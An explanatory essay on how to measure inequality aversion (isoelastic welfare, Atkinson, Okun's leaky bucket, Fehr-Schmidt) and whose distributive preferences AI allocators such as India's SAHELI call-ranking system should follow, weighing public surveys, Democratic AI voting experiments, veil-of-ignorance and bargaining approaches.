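# Whose inequality aversion should AI decision-makers match?

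## What inequality aversion means and how it is measured

Inequality aversion is the willingness to give up some of a total, or some of one's own share, for a more equal distribution. Economists developed a way to measure it around 1970, mainly to compare income distributions and judge taxes. That measure now matters for software too. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) describes large language models as increasingly common intermediaries in decisions, acting as proxies for people, autonomous agents or central decision-makers. The allocation problems it lists include public housing, computing time and inherited estates. Here, an "AI allocator" is an AI system that decides or recommends who gets how much of something.

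One such allocator, SAHELI, came into use in India in April 2022. The charity ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them very poor, and many stop listening. Health workers can phone some of them to encourage them to listen again, but far fewer than have enrolled. SAHELI therefore ranks the mothers each week, and the workers call those at the top. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 350,000 mothers have benefited.

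SAHELI counts a mother as 1 in any week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as 0 otherwise. It looks for the calling schedule with the highest expected total over time, so it ranks each mother by how much a call would add to that total. If a call would probably not get her listening again, she ranks low, however badly off she is. This method worked better than calling women in turn, the more equal procedure, in a pilot with 23,003 mothers. Ranking reduced the decline in listening by 32 percent compared with no calls at all, while calling in turn reduced it by 5.2 percent, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance.

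Maximising total benefit can leave some people behind. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a programme that sends blood-sugar monitors to people with diabetes. Some patients improve quickly with a monitor, while others need one for about twice as long to reach the same state of health. An allocator that maximises total improvement therefore keeps serving the quick responders, and the slow ones fall behind. Handing out monitors equally doesn't solve the problem, because some would go to patients who improve without one. The paper's smallest numerical example has two groups and two units of budget. If both units go to the more responsive group, the less responsive group's outcome is 1 and the more responsive group's is 12, for a total of 13. Giving each group one unit produces 3 and 8, a total of 11. Giving both units to the less responsive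 group produces 5 and 4, a total of 9.

A reasonable person could defend any of these, and somebody has to pick. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) built an allocation system in which the user picks by selecting the formula that weighs one group's gains against another's. This makes the choice visible but leaves open which formula the user should select and why this user's view should count. The question is what an AI allocator's benchmark should be, meaning the person, group, procedure or principle whose distributive preference it ought to follow. To compare candidates, we first need a way to state a distributive preference exactly.

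### A number for inequality aversion

The usual tool is the isoelastic welfare function, which scores a distribution by transforming what each person has and adding up the results:

W = [x₁^(1−ε) + x₂^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)] / (1−ε)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the amounts that the n people have, and ε (epsilon), which is zero or more, measures inequality aversion. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms replaces it. For someone who has x, a small gain is worth x^(−ε) per unit. At ε = 0 an extra unit counts the same whoever gets it, so only the total matters. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) trace this position to Jeremy Bentham. As ε rises, gains to people with little count for more relative to gains to others. As ε approaches infinity, only the worst-off person counts, a position Layard and Oparina associate with John Rawls.

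The score W has no intuitive unit, so in 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson converted it into an equally distributed equivalent, which is the amount that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. It equals the average of the x^(1−ε) terms, raised to the power 1/(1−ε).

If one person has 10 and another has 40, the equally distributed equivalent at ε = 0 is the plain average, 25. At ε = 0.5 it is 22.5, found by averaging the square roots (3.16 and 6.32, which gives 4.74) and squaring the result. At ε = 1 it is the geometric mean, the square root of 10 × 40, or 20. At ε = 2 it is 16. A judge with an ε of 1 is therefore indifferent between this division and one that gives each person 20, although the equal division totals 40 rather than 50. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025), a thesis that uses the same measure, describes the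 shortfall from the average as the fraction one would give up to have equality at the same level of welfare. In this example, that fraction is 10 percent at ε = 0.5, 20 percent at ε = 1 and 36 percent at ε = 2.

*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that Atkinson's measure rests on explicit value judgements, which he attributed to a hypothetical independent judge. (The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but according to Aaberge and his co-authors (2017), Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own article.) A hypothetical judge is good enough for a statistician, who can print results for several values of ε and let readers choose, but an allocator has to settle on one value to decide where to send the monitors.

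The value of ε can change which outcomes are chosen. In the example from Killian and colleagues, the choice is 1 and 12 when ε is below about 0.4, 3 and 8 when it is between about 0.4 and 1.8, and 5 and 4 when it is higher. Published estimates of ε for income fall in all three ranges. Layard and Oparina put them at anywhere from 0.1 to over 3, depending on the method.

When ε is 1 or more, the function also gives an equivalent of zero if even one person has nothing, no matter how much everyone else has. The electricity thesis avoids this at ε = 1 by averaging only over people with positive amounts, but this leaves out the people with nothing, which is odd for a measure of inequality aversion. The problem would be acute for a system like SAHELI, where a mother's weekly score is either 1 or 0. Anyone who wanted SAHELI to give more weight to equality would have to apply ε to a measure that varies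 more gradually, such as a mother's listening over several months.

### The leaky bucket

Arthur Okun, who chaired President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers, asked about the same trade-off in a more intuitive way. Reed College's *Arthur Okun and the "Leaky Bucket"* (2016) reproduces the passage from his 1975 book. Okun imagines taxing each affluent American family $4,000 to help poor families. The affluent families' incomes average $45,000 and the poor families' average $5,000. There are four poor families for each affluent one, so each should receive $1,000. But Okun compares the transfer to carrying money in a leaky bucket, because administration uses up some of it and both the tax and the benefit weaken people's incentives to work and save. He asks readers how much leakage they would accept before calling off the transfer.

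With the isoelastic function, ε determines the answer. Taking one small unit from the person with 40 lowers welfare by 40^(−ε). If a fraction r of that unit reaches the person with 10, welfare rises by r × 10^(−ε). The gain exceeds the loss when r is greater than (10/40)^ε, or 4^(−ε).

| ε | Equally distributed equivalent of 10 and 40 | Share of a small transfer that must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | all of it |
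| 0.5 | 22.5 | more than a half |
| 1 | 20 | more than a quarter |
| 2 | 16 | more than a sixteenth |

The figures depend only on the ratio of the two incomes, so they would be the same for 10,000 and 40,000. According to The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment*, Okun would accept a leak of up to 60 percent. The affluent families in the example had nine times the income of the poor ones, and at that ratio a 60 percent limit corresponds to an ε of about 0.4. The choice between the two patient groups switches from 1 and 12 to 3 and 8 at almost exactly the same ε.

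The rule in the table holds only for very small transfers. If a transfer takes 20 from the person with 40, at ε = 2, a sixth of it has to arrive, compared with a sixteenth of a very small transfer, because the giver gets poorer along the way and each further unit lost matters more. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, think that presentations of ε often mislead people on this point. It sounds extreme to say that ε = 2 justifies wasting three quarters of a small transfer from a person twice as rich. Yet the same value follows from a principle that many would find moderate, that a sizeable transfer is worthwhile if the richer person loses the same percentage of income as the poorer one gains, as long as the richer person does not end up with less than the poorer one. When the donor is twice as rich, this principle allows half of the transfer to be wasted.

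Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a different test, which pushes intuition towards higher values of ε. Two people start with equal incomes, and the test is how much one may lose so that the other can become richer without limit. If ε is 1 or less, that person may lose everything. At ε = 2 the loss can never exceed half of the original income, and at ε = 3 it can never exceed about 30 percent. Fleurbaey and Zambrano find it hard to defend total sacrifice for the sake of a billionaire, and they point out that applied work often uses 0.5 and 1. This is a serious objection to using 0.5 for all purposes, but it has less force for an allocator of phone calls or glucose monitors, where nobody's gain can grow without limit.

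### Money and wellbeing

An ε measured over incomes can mix two different beliefs. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains the appeal of Okun's transfer by noting that losing a dollar hurts a rich person less than gaining it helps a poor one. Someone can accept this and favor the transfer only because it increases total wellbeing, without objecting to inequality itself. Someone else may believe that unequal wellbeing is itself bad, so the same improvement in wellbeing is worth more when it goes to a miserable person than to a contented one.

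If wellbeing equals income^(1−a), where a measures how quickly money loses its value as people get richer, and a judge applies the isoelastic function to wellbeing with an aversion of b, then the judge's ε over incomes is a + b − ab, for a and b below 1. Suppose Ruth believes that money loses value as people get richer (a = 0.5) and cares only about total wellbeing (b = 0), while Omar believes that a dollar does everyone equal good (a = 0) and objects to unequal wellbeing (b = 0.5). Both have an ε of 0.5 over incomes, so they agree about every tax and every leaky bucket. But they disagree about how to divide relief from pain, because Ruth wants the largest total and Omar also cares how it is distributed. A judge who shares both views, with a and b each at 0.5, has an ε of 0.75.

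Layard and Oparina note that economists usually interpret a welfare function over incomes in Ruth's way, which assumes a judge who, like Bentham, cares only about total wellbeing. Their own survey asked the British public about gains in life satisfaction, to measure aversion to unequal wellbeing directly. The distinction matters for AI allocators because many of them divide something other than money. An ε taken from a survey about incomes also reflects respondents' beliefs about the value of a dollar. Health or attention may have diminishing returns too, but there is no reason to expect the same rate as for money.

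### People with a stake in the result

The judge in all these examples stands outside the division. Most people who argue about shares do not. A stakeholder is someone whose own payoff depends on the division they choose or judge, and the standard model of how stakeholders react to inequality comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two people, where the stakeholder gets x and the other person gets y, it runs:

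U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The parameter α, often called envy, measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other person, and β, often called guilt, measures how much they dislike having more. Only one can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is no stronger than envy and lies between 0 and 1. A person with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone poorer. A person with α = 4 would pay a dollar to make a richer person lose $1.25.

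Suppose the person with 40 can keep it, leaving the other with 10, or can split the money into 25 each. Keeping it is worth 40 − 30β to her, and splitting is worth 25, so she splits only if her β is above 0.5. The average guilt estimate that Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, calculated is 0.29. At that value keeping the 40 is worth 31.3 to her, and she keeps it. Now look from the other side. With their average envy estimate of 0.43, the division is worth 10 − 12.9, or −2.9, to the person with 10, who would sooner see both of them get nothing. (The model is also cruder than people are. If the choice is how to divide a fixed sum, it predicts that a person with β below 0.5 keeps everything and a person with β above 0.5 splits evenly, whereas experimenters usually see a lot of choices in between.)

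Fehr and Schmidt's model is not much use to a planner, because the inequality aversion in it is "self-centered", as they put it. People compare their own payoff with everyone else's and do not care about gaps among the others. Suppose a planner with a fixed payoff of 100 divides money between two other people. If they get 10 and 40, she is ahead of them by 90 and 60. If they get 25 each, she is ahead of each by 75. Her guilt in the model is proportional to the sum of these gaps, which is 150 either way, so she is indifferent between the two divisions. If her payoff is 0, she envies both of them and would like them to have less. An AI allocator has no payoff to compare with anyone's, so whoever wanted to give it human levels of envy and guilt would have to invent one.

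### Spectators and the reasons for inequality

A spectator divides money between other people and has no stake in the result, which is much closer to an allocator's position. In the typical experiment, two workers have done a job, one has received all the pay, and the spectator may move any part of it to the other.

To summarise what spectators do, researchers often use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, use it to score language models that hand out work, and they give the general formula. It adds up the gaps between each person and every other, counting each pair in both directions, and divides the sum by twice the average amount times the square of the number of people. For amounts of 10 and 40, that is 60 / 200, or 0.3. With two people this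 formula cannot go above 0.5, even when one of them has everything, so studies of pairs need a rescaled version, the gap divided by the total, which gives 0.6 for the same amounts. Both versions measure how unequal a division is but, unlike ε, do not set a rate for trading equality against the total.

Spectators' choices depend heavily on why one worker ended up with the money. Researchers distinguish three fairness views. Egalitarians accept no inequality, meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept both kinds. An experiment in 60 countries found that large numbers of people hold each view.

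No single value of ε can explain how a meritocrat responds to both lucky and earned inequality. Suppose a lottery gives one worker 6 dollars and another nothing. A meritocrat would move 3 dollars to the second worker. Suppose she would do so even if 50 cents were lost in the transfer, leaving 3 dollars and 2.50. Since this lowers the total, her choice makes sense only if her ε is above zero. If the 6 dollars instead went to the worker who got more done, she would leave the money where it is, even if nothing would be lost by moving it. But at any ε above zero, an even split of the same total scores higher than 6 and 0, so this choice is inconsistent with every value that would explain the first.

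The function takes only amounts as inputs, and the amounts are the same in both cases. Layard and Oparina list symmetry among the requirements for a social welfare function, meaning that the score stays the same if two people trade places. A meritocrat rejects symmetry because she thinks it better for the 6 dollars to go to the worker who earned them. A researcher can still fit an ε to her answers, but it will be high if the questions mention a lottery and low if they mention effort. If they mention neither, it will depend on how she thinks rich people get their money.

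An allocator with a meritocratic benchmark would therefore need information about how people came to have what they have, which it will often lack. Verma and colleagues report that mothers drop out of the Indian programme for reasons that include unreliable access to a phone and a limited understanding of why the messages matter. A meritocrat would probably call the missing phone bad luck, but might be unsure whether to say the same of a mother who has a phone and does not listen, whereas SAHELI's objective scores both mothers as 0.

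## The case for matching what the public prefers

No formula can settle whether SAHELI should call the mothers who would benefit most from a call or the mothers who are worst off, so perhaps the people who live with the result should decide. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes this as a basic intuition about what democracy is good for. People want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. A mother whom an allocator ranks low every week has hardly any control over whether she gets a call, and she may not know that a ranking exists.

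If AI systems don't match what the public prefers, developers will choose how averse to inequality they should be, without a public mandate to do so. Layard and Oparina call the proper degree of egalitarianism an ethical question with no scientific answer. If they are right, an engineer's opinion about inequality aversion (ε) has no more authority than any other member of the public's. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) compare AI companies with social media platforms, which presented their moderation and ranking as neutral. By the time it was clear that both involved value judgements, the platforms had become very hard to avoid. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale accuse AI labs of "private, unaccountable sovereignty" over what counts as appropriate behaviour for users worldwide.

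A rule that ignores public preferences may also fail in practice, because people who find it unfair can refuse to cooperate, cheat, or vote out whoever imposed it. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) discusses the AI Economist, a system that learned to set taxes in an economy of simulated people. Its designers had it maximise output multiplied by a measure of equality. It arrived at rates above 50 percent for every income level, and up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that these rates would be politically acceptable anywhere.

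Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes a more philosophical version of the argument. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, and that this doesn't require identifying the true moral principles first. Finding such principles takes more than a survey, since people may not endorse their first answer on reflection, but the test is still whether the people concerned accept them.

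### Which public?

"The public" can mean the people a decision affects, the citizens of a country, or everyone alive. These groups can want different things.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea that affected people should have influence back to the Codex of Justinian, and note that many credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl applied it to governments. Many later writers extend it to companies and charities, which matters here because both run allocators. A model that followed this principle would take its inequality aversion (ε) from the people each decision affects, such as patients when dividing glucose monitors or tenants when dividing flats, whatever country they lived in.

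Affected people do not always deserve a vote, though. *The All-Affected Principle* also counts weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects of their actions. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who care deeply about whom someone marries but should have no say in it. Job candidates should not vote on whom a university hires, either. A kidney waiting list raises the same difficulty, since every patient on it could reasonably vote for himself. Affected people are stakeholders in the sense used earlier, and their answers mix a view of fairness with what they stand to gain.

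The citizens of a whole country are closer to spectators, because most of them gain little from any one programme. The traditional reason for giving them control is that the state can force them to obey, so they should have influence over what it does. Layard and Oparina take this national approach to public policy. They use the median citizen's view for ethical and political reasons, citing the proposition that the median voter's view should be decisive. At least half of citizens prefer the median ε or a lower value, and at least half prefer the median or a higher value, so no majority would support a move in either direction. An average lacks this property, because a few people with extreme views can shift it a long way.

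One survey put the median ε, a measure of inequality aversion, at about 0.5 for life satisfaction. Suppose an AI used that value to choose between two policies that cost the same. The first raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, and the second raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second helps more people, but the median respondent gave the step from 2 to 3 twice the weight of the step from 8 to 9, so the AI would choose the first. A model used in many countries would need a separate value of ε for each.

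The philosopher Robert Goodin defends the widest version of the all-affected principle. According to Fung and Gray, he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* criticizes the principle but accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group, so nobody can list the affected people beforehand. The paper also points out that this reading makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries around groups of voters. For an AI model, it would mean one level of inequality aversion for the whole world. The most populous countries would largely determine that level, and most people in a small country might dislike it.

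These versions conflict when one decision affects people in two countries. Suppose the quick responders in the glucose-monitor example live in country A, where the median ε is 0.3, and the slow responders live in country B, where it is 2. A's public would choose 1 for the slow group and 12 for the quick group. B's public would choose 5 and 4. If the world median is 1, humanity would choose 3 and 8, which is neither country's first choice.

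Even if we ask only the patients, someone must decide how much each vote counts. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, would give more weight to people whom the decision affects more. The slow group's result can vary by 4 (from 1 to 5) and the quick group's by 8 (from 4 to 12), so quick responders would get twice the weight if we measure stakes in raw outcomes. Angell and Huseby reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rival proposal to adjust people's votes according to how well off they are, which would presumably help the slow responders. Either way, whoever sets the weights must already take a view about equality, which is what we wanted to learn from the vote.

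*Who Should Decide?* concludes that no general principle can identify the right decision-makers, because the answer depends on the purpose of the practice and on local circumstances. This seems right for AI allocators. A health ministry has good reason to make its system follow the national public's preferences, while paying close attention to patients' interests. A firm that uses AI to share out overtime has better reason to ask its own workers. Choosing the default setting for a general-purpose model is harder, because its developer cannot foresee which decisions people will use it for. The case for the worldwide version is strongest there, though mostly because the other two versions give no answer.

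### How much people's wishes for AI vary

A worldwide benchmark would be less of a problem if people mostly agreed. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected evidence on this from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that match the censuses of the United Kingdom and the United States. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied the answers to one of its open-ended questions, which asked participants from 75 countries to describe how an AI model should always behave. The answers averaged 40 words. One researcher sorted them all by the values they mentioned, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them. The two agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

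Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent of people, and no other value reached 25 percent. Some of these people wanted facts backed by expert consensus, others wanted all sides so that they could judge for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Of the about 15 percent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent did not. Safety restrictions also divided people, with some calling them protection and others censorship. Only 12 percent asked for fairness or equality. Most of them wanted the AI to be fair or to avoid discrimination, and just a few wanted it to actively promote equality.

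Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale use these results to argue for pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to reflect a range of human values rather than one averaged set. Developers commonly train a model by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer, then combine everyone's choices into a single score for the model to maximise. This hides disagreement and can obscure what a minority wants. The comparisons also leave out people's reasons and any conditions they would attach, such as "only if I ask for it". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that companies adapt their models to different value systems and involve more varied people in governing them.

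The evidence shows that people disagree, but it has limits as a guide to allocation. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, few of them from poorer countries, and nobody asked them to divide anything. They wrote whatever came to mind, so a person who did not mention equality may still care about it.

A more basic difficulty is that personalised models can represent people's disagreement about how to divide resources, but somebody still has to resolve it. A chatbot can be warm with one user and formal with another, and both get what they want. But when there are two glucose monitors to divide, choosing one user's preferred division rules out another's.

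### The Democratic AI experiment

One way to decide whose inequality aversion an AI should match is to let people vote. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, DeepMind researchers Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to design a redistribution rule that people would vote for. They wanted to avoid having AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, choose the objective themselves.

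Each game had four players. In every round, one "head" player received 10 coins, and three "tail" players each received the same amount, which was 10 or fewer. Chance alone determined who was the head. Each player decided how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a redistribution rule divided it among the players.

The researchers began with three standard rules. The strict egalitarian rule divided the fund equally. The libertarian rule returned to each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a player who gave 2 coins out of 2 received as much as one who gave 10 out of 10. This last rule is close to the meritocratic view, since it rewards players for what they choose to give and ignores their luck in how many coins they started with.

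The table shows what players would end a round with if the tail players started with 2 coins each and contributed everything.

| Rule | Head gives all 10 coins | Head gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | head 6.4, each tail 6.4 | head 12.4, each tail 2.4 |
| Libertarian | head 16, each tail 3.2 | head 10, each tail 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | head 6.4, each tail 6.4 | head 10, each tail 3.2 |

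A selfish head player would contribute only under the libertarian rule, a rule that leaves the tail players far behind. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under strict equality and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players in the unequal games learned to give more, while the head player's contributions stayed about the same.

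Koster and colleagues then looked for a rule that players would like better. Training an AI system with live participants would have been too slow and expensive, so they first trained neural networks to imitate thousands of earlier participants. These simulated players tended to vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins, because this had best predicted real votes in pilot studies. The AI system proposed ways of dividing the fund and adjusted them to win more simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other standard rules in simulated elections.

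The resulting rule also paid people according to the fraction of their coins that they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The researchers tested it on 2,508 new participants, who played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under another rule, then voted on which to use for a final set of rounds with more money at stake. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against strict equality, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the more equal games. When the tail players had only 2 or 4 coins, it got 47.4 percent of the votes, and Koster and colleagues concluded that the two rules were equally good choices in those games.

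The researchers also trained a second system on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When the starting coins were unequal, it learned to pay mainly the three tail players, who held most of the votes. But real head players stopped contributing, everyone lost out, and 57.2 percent of 736 participants preferred the original AI rule. This is direct evidence for the argument about consent, because a rule that favoured three players out of four failed when the fourth stopped contributing. In another comparison, 61 people trained for about an hour and then divided the fund themselves, earning £2 for every vote they won. Players preferred the AI's rule to theirs by 62.4 percent to 37.6 percent. The human referees gave too little to tail players who had contributed generously from small amounts.

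The vote shares are weaker evidence about inequality aversion than they appear, because the voters had a personal stake in the result. The preprint by Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) reports a questionnaire that participants answered after voting. Their beliefs about which rule would be better for them personally predicted their votes far better than their beliefs about which was fairer. Adding the Gini coefficient to the statistical model of votes did not improve it. So the system found a rule that people liked to play under, but the votes do not show how much equality they would choose for others.

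The researchers still made other choices in the experiment. They recruited the voters, who were online workers in Britain and the United States, decided that a simple majority would win, and picked the rival rules. *HCMD-zero* (2022) removed the need for rival rules by starting from a random rule, having people vote between two versions of it, and training the next version on their votes. Tacchetti and colleagues report that about seven cycles produced a rule more popular than strong rules designed by humans.

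Neither method let voters discuss the rules with one another, which Tacchetti and colleagues consider a serious gap in any claim that such methods are democratic. Koster and colleagues did not know whether people would vote differently if someone explained the rules in words, or if voters knew that an AI had designed one of the rules. They presented their work as a way to find promising policies for elected representatives to consider, and explicitly rejected government by AI. Three years later, Tacchetti and colleagues still described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

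### Adapted preferences, minorities and false beliefs

People may accept inequality because they are used to it. Someone who has always come last may stop expecting anything better, and a survey will then record her resignation as approval. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) raise the related problem that a preference shows which option a person ranks higher but not why. If someone puts career before relationships, the ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. They note that the economist Amartya Sen and others have criticised using people's choices to measure what benefits them.

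It is hard to tell how much this distorts views about inequality. If people simply came to accept their disadvantage, the worst-off would object to inequality least. In Layard and Oparina's survey, the poorest respondents were somewhat less averse to inequality than the richest, but the least satisfied were much more averse than the most satisfied.

Some theorists reply that we should correct preferences before using them, for example by asking what people would want with full information and no bias. Edelman and colleagues answer that each correction depends on a standard from outside the preferences, such as a view of what counts as full information. They intend this as a criticism of relying on preferences, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to overrule the public, because deciding that a poor woman's tolerance of inequality is not really hers requires such a standard. Developers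 have also adapted to their own circumstances, which are usually comfortable. The objection that preferences adapt to circumstances is a good reason to ask people in several ways and see which answers persist, but a much weaker reason for developers to substitute their own preferences.

Majorities may also neglect minorities. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it was less acute in their game, because disadvantaged players outnumbered advantaged ones, as they do in most real income distributions. This is not true for every allocator. If most patients in a diabetes programme respond quickly to monitors, a self-interested majority will vote to give the slow responders none. Koster and colleagues suggest building protection for minorities into the system's objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. This could work well, but the protection would then come from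 a principle rather than from the vote. Asking the wider public might also help, since people with nothing to gain have less reason to neglect anyone.

Preferences can also rest on false beliefs. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that contained factual claims, 9 of which had at least one error. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes, even though participants requested truthfulness more often than anything else. Another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

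Suppose a man opposes a transfer to poor families because he thinks 90 percent of the money will be wasted, when in fact 10 percent will. An allocator that copied his opposition would also copy his mistake. The best reply is to ask him only about his values and get the facts elsewhere. Okun's leaky bucket thought experiment does this, since people are asked how much of a transfer they would accept losing, and the actual loss can be measured separately. This approach works less well for beliefs about whether rich people earned their money, because people disagree about what counts as earning it as well as about the facts.

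Respondents can also misunderstand the question. About a fifth of the people in Layard and Oparina's survey said the questions made no sense to them, and their measured inequality aversion was close to zero. Layard and Oparina think that including them may have made the British public look less averse to inequality than it is.

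## The case for considered judgment, a principle or an official value

Surveys pick up people's mistakes and self-interest along with their values, so many writers want AI allocators to follow a more considered benchmark. This could be what people would choose if they were informed and impartial, a principle that suits the allocator's job, or a number that a public body has already adopted. It helps to compare these benchmarks by asking who chose each one and what happens if the public rejects it.

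### What people would choose behind a veil

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes AI systems that would act on what people would want if they knew more or thought harder. This would correct the mistake of the man who overestimates how much of a transfer will be wasted, but it would not remove self-interest. A patient who responds quickly to a glucose monitor could know every relevant fact and still want both monitors for her own group.

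The usual remedy is to choose a rule from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in the resulting distribution one will hold. The economist John Harsanyi used this idea in the 1950s to argue for maximising total wellbeing. Suppose Ana must divide the two monitors before she learns whether she is a quick or a slow responder, and each is equally likely. Every division is then a gamble for her. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, she should multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and pick the gamble with the highest sum. Each of n positions has probability 1/n, so this sum is the average utility. Ana therefore picks the division with the highest average, which also has the highest total if the number of people is fixed. This is the division Bentham would choose, even though Ana considered only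 her own interests.

AI researchers tend to cite a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955, which does without the veil. It assumes that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI's do too, and that everyone agrees about probabilities. It also assumes that if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI. It follows that the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's own:

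U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. A planner who counted slow responders ten times as much as quick ones would still satisfy all its assumptions. Harsanyi got equal weights by returning to the veil of ignorance, where Ana has the same chance of being anyone.

Both arguments are about utility, so neither implies that money or health should go wherever it adds most to the total. Suppose that Ana's utility from an outcome x is x^(1−ε) / (1−ε). Her expected utility is then the isoelastic welfare score divided by the number of people, so she ranks every division as a judge with the same ε would, although her ε measures aversion to risk rather than to inequality. The equally distributed equivalent becomes the certain amount that she would accept in place of the gamble. The table gives that amount for the three ways of dividing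 the monitors, with the slow group's outcome first and the two groups equal in size.

| Ana's ε | 1 and 12 | 3 and 8 | 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.50 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 4.90 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| extremely high | about 1 | about 3 | about 4 |

Ana's choice changes with ε just as the judge's does. The veil makes her impartial, but it doesn't settle how much risk she should take, and people differ about that. So we now have to ask whose risk aversion an allocator should match, instead of whose inequality aversion.

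Risk aversion is also an odd basis for dividing things between people. Ana might refuse gambles because they make her anxious, or take them because she enjoys them, and neither reason has any bearing on how much good a monitor does anyone. A gambler who loses also had a chance of winning, whereas slow responders whom an allocator leaves at 1 never had any chance of being quick responders, and the other group's 12 doesn't compensate them.

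Rawls took this kind of objection seriously. In A Theory of Justice (1971), he used a veil to choose principles for a society's basic institutions. His choosers know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, gender, talents, religion or idea of a good life. Rawls considered their agreement fair because none of them can tailor a principle to his own advantage. Unlike Harsanyi, he gave them no probabilities, so they can't calculate an average. He thought they would choose cautiously, since they might spend their whole lives in the worst position. They would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, then allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged. Applied to money alone, this last condition is the case where ε approaches infinity.

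Harsanyi replied that no sensible person decides by looking only at the worst outcome. Under that rule, someone with a tedious job in New York would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane there might crash. Rawls wrote in 1974 that he did not intend his principle for small-scale matters such as how a doctor should treat patients, so one could not cite him to defend an allocator that gave both monitors to the slow responders.

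In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) concludes from this dispute that hiding people's identities does not by itself give priority to the worst-off. Whether it does depends on what we assume about probabilities and risk. Experimenters can put real people behind a veil and see what they choose, which at least replaces an assumption about risk with a measurement.

### What people would agree to

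Another idealised approach is to ask what people would agree to while knowing who they are. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should approximate the agreements people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. One way to define the ideal agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the option with the highest product when everyone's gains, compared with having no agreement, are multiplied together.

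In the monitor example, the slow group would be at 1 and the quick group at 4 if neither got a monitor. Giving both monitors to the quick group would raise it by 8, and giving both to the slow group would raise it by 4, but in either case the other group gains nothing, so the product of the gains is 0. With one monitor each, the slow group gains 2 and the quick group gains 4, for a product of 8, so the parties would agree on this split, which puts them at 3 and 8.

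This formula is attractive because nobody had to supply an ε. But multiplying gains ranks options in the same way as adding their logarithms, so the formula amounts to applying an ε of 1 to gains. It also ignores how well off people were to begin with. If the slow group had started at 101 instead of 1 and gained the same amounts, the answer would not change, even though this group would no longer be the worse-off one. Ignoring starting points is reasonable for a bargain, since a party who can live comfortably without a deal has no reason to accept a poor one, but it is less obviously reasonable for a health programme.

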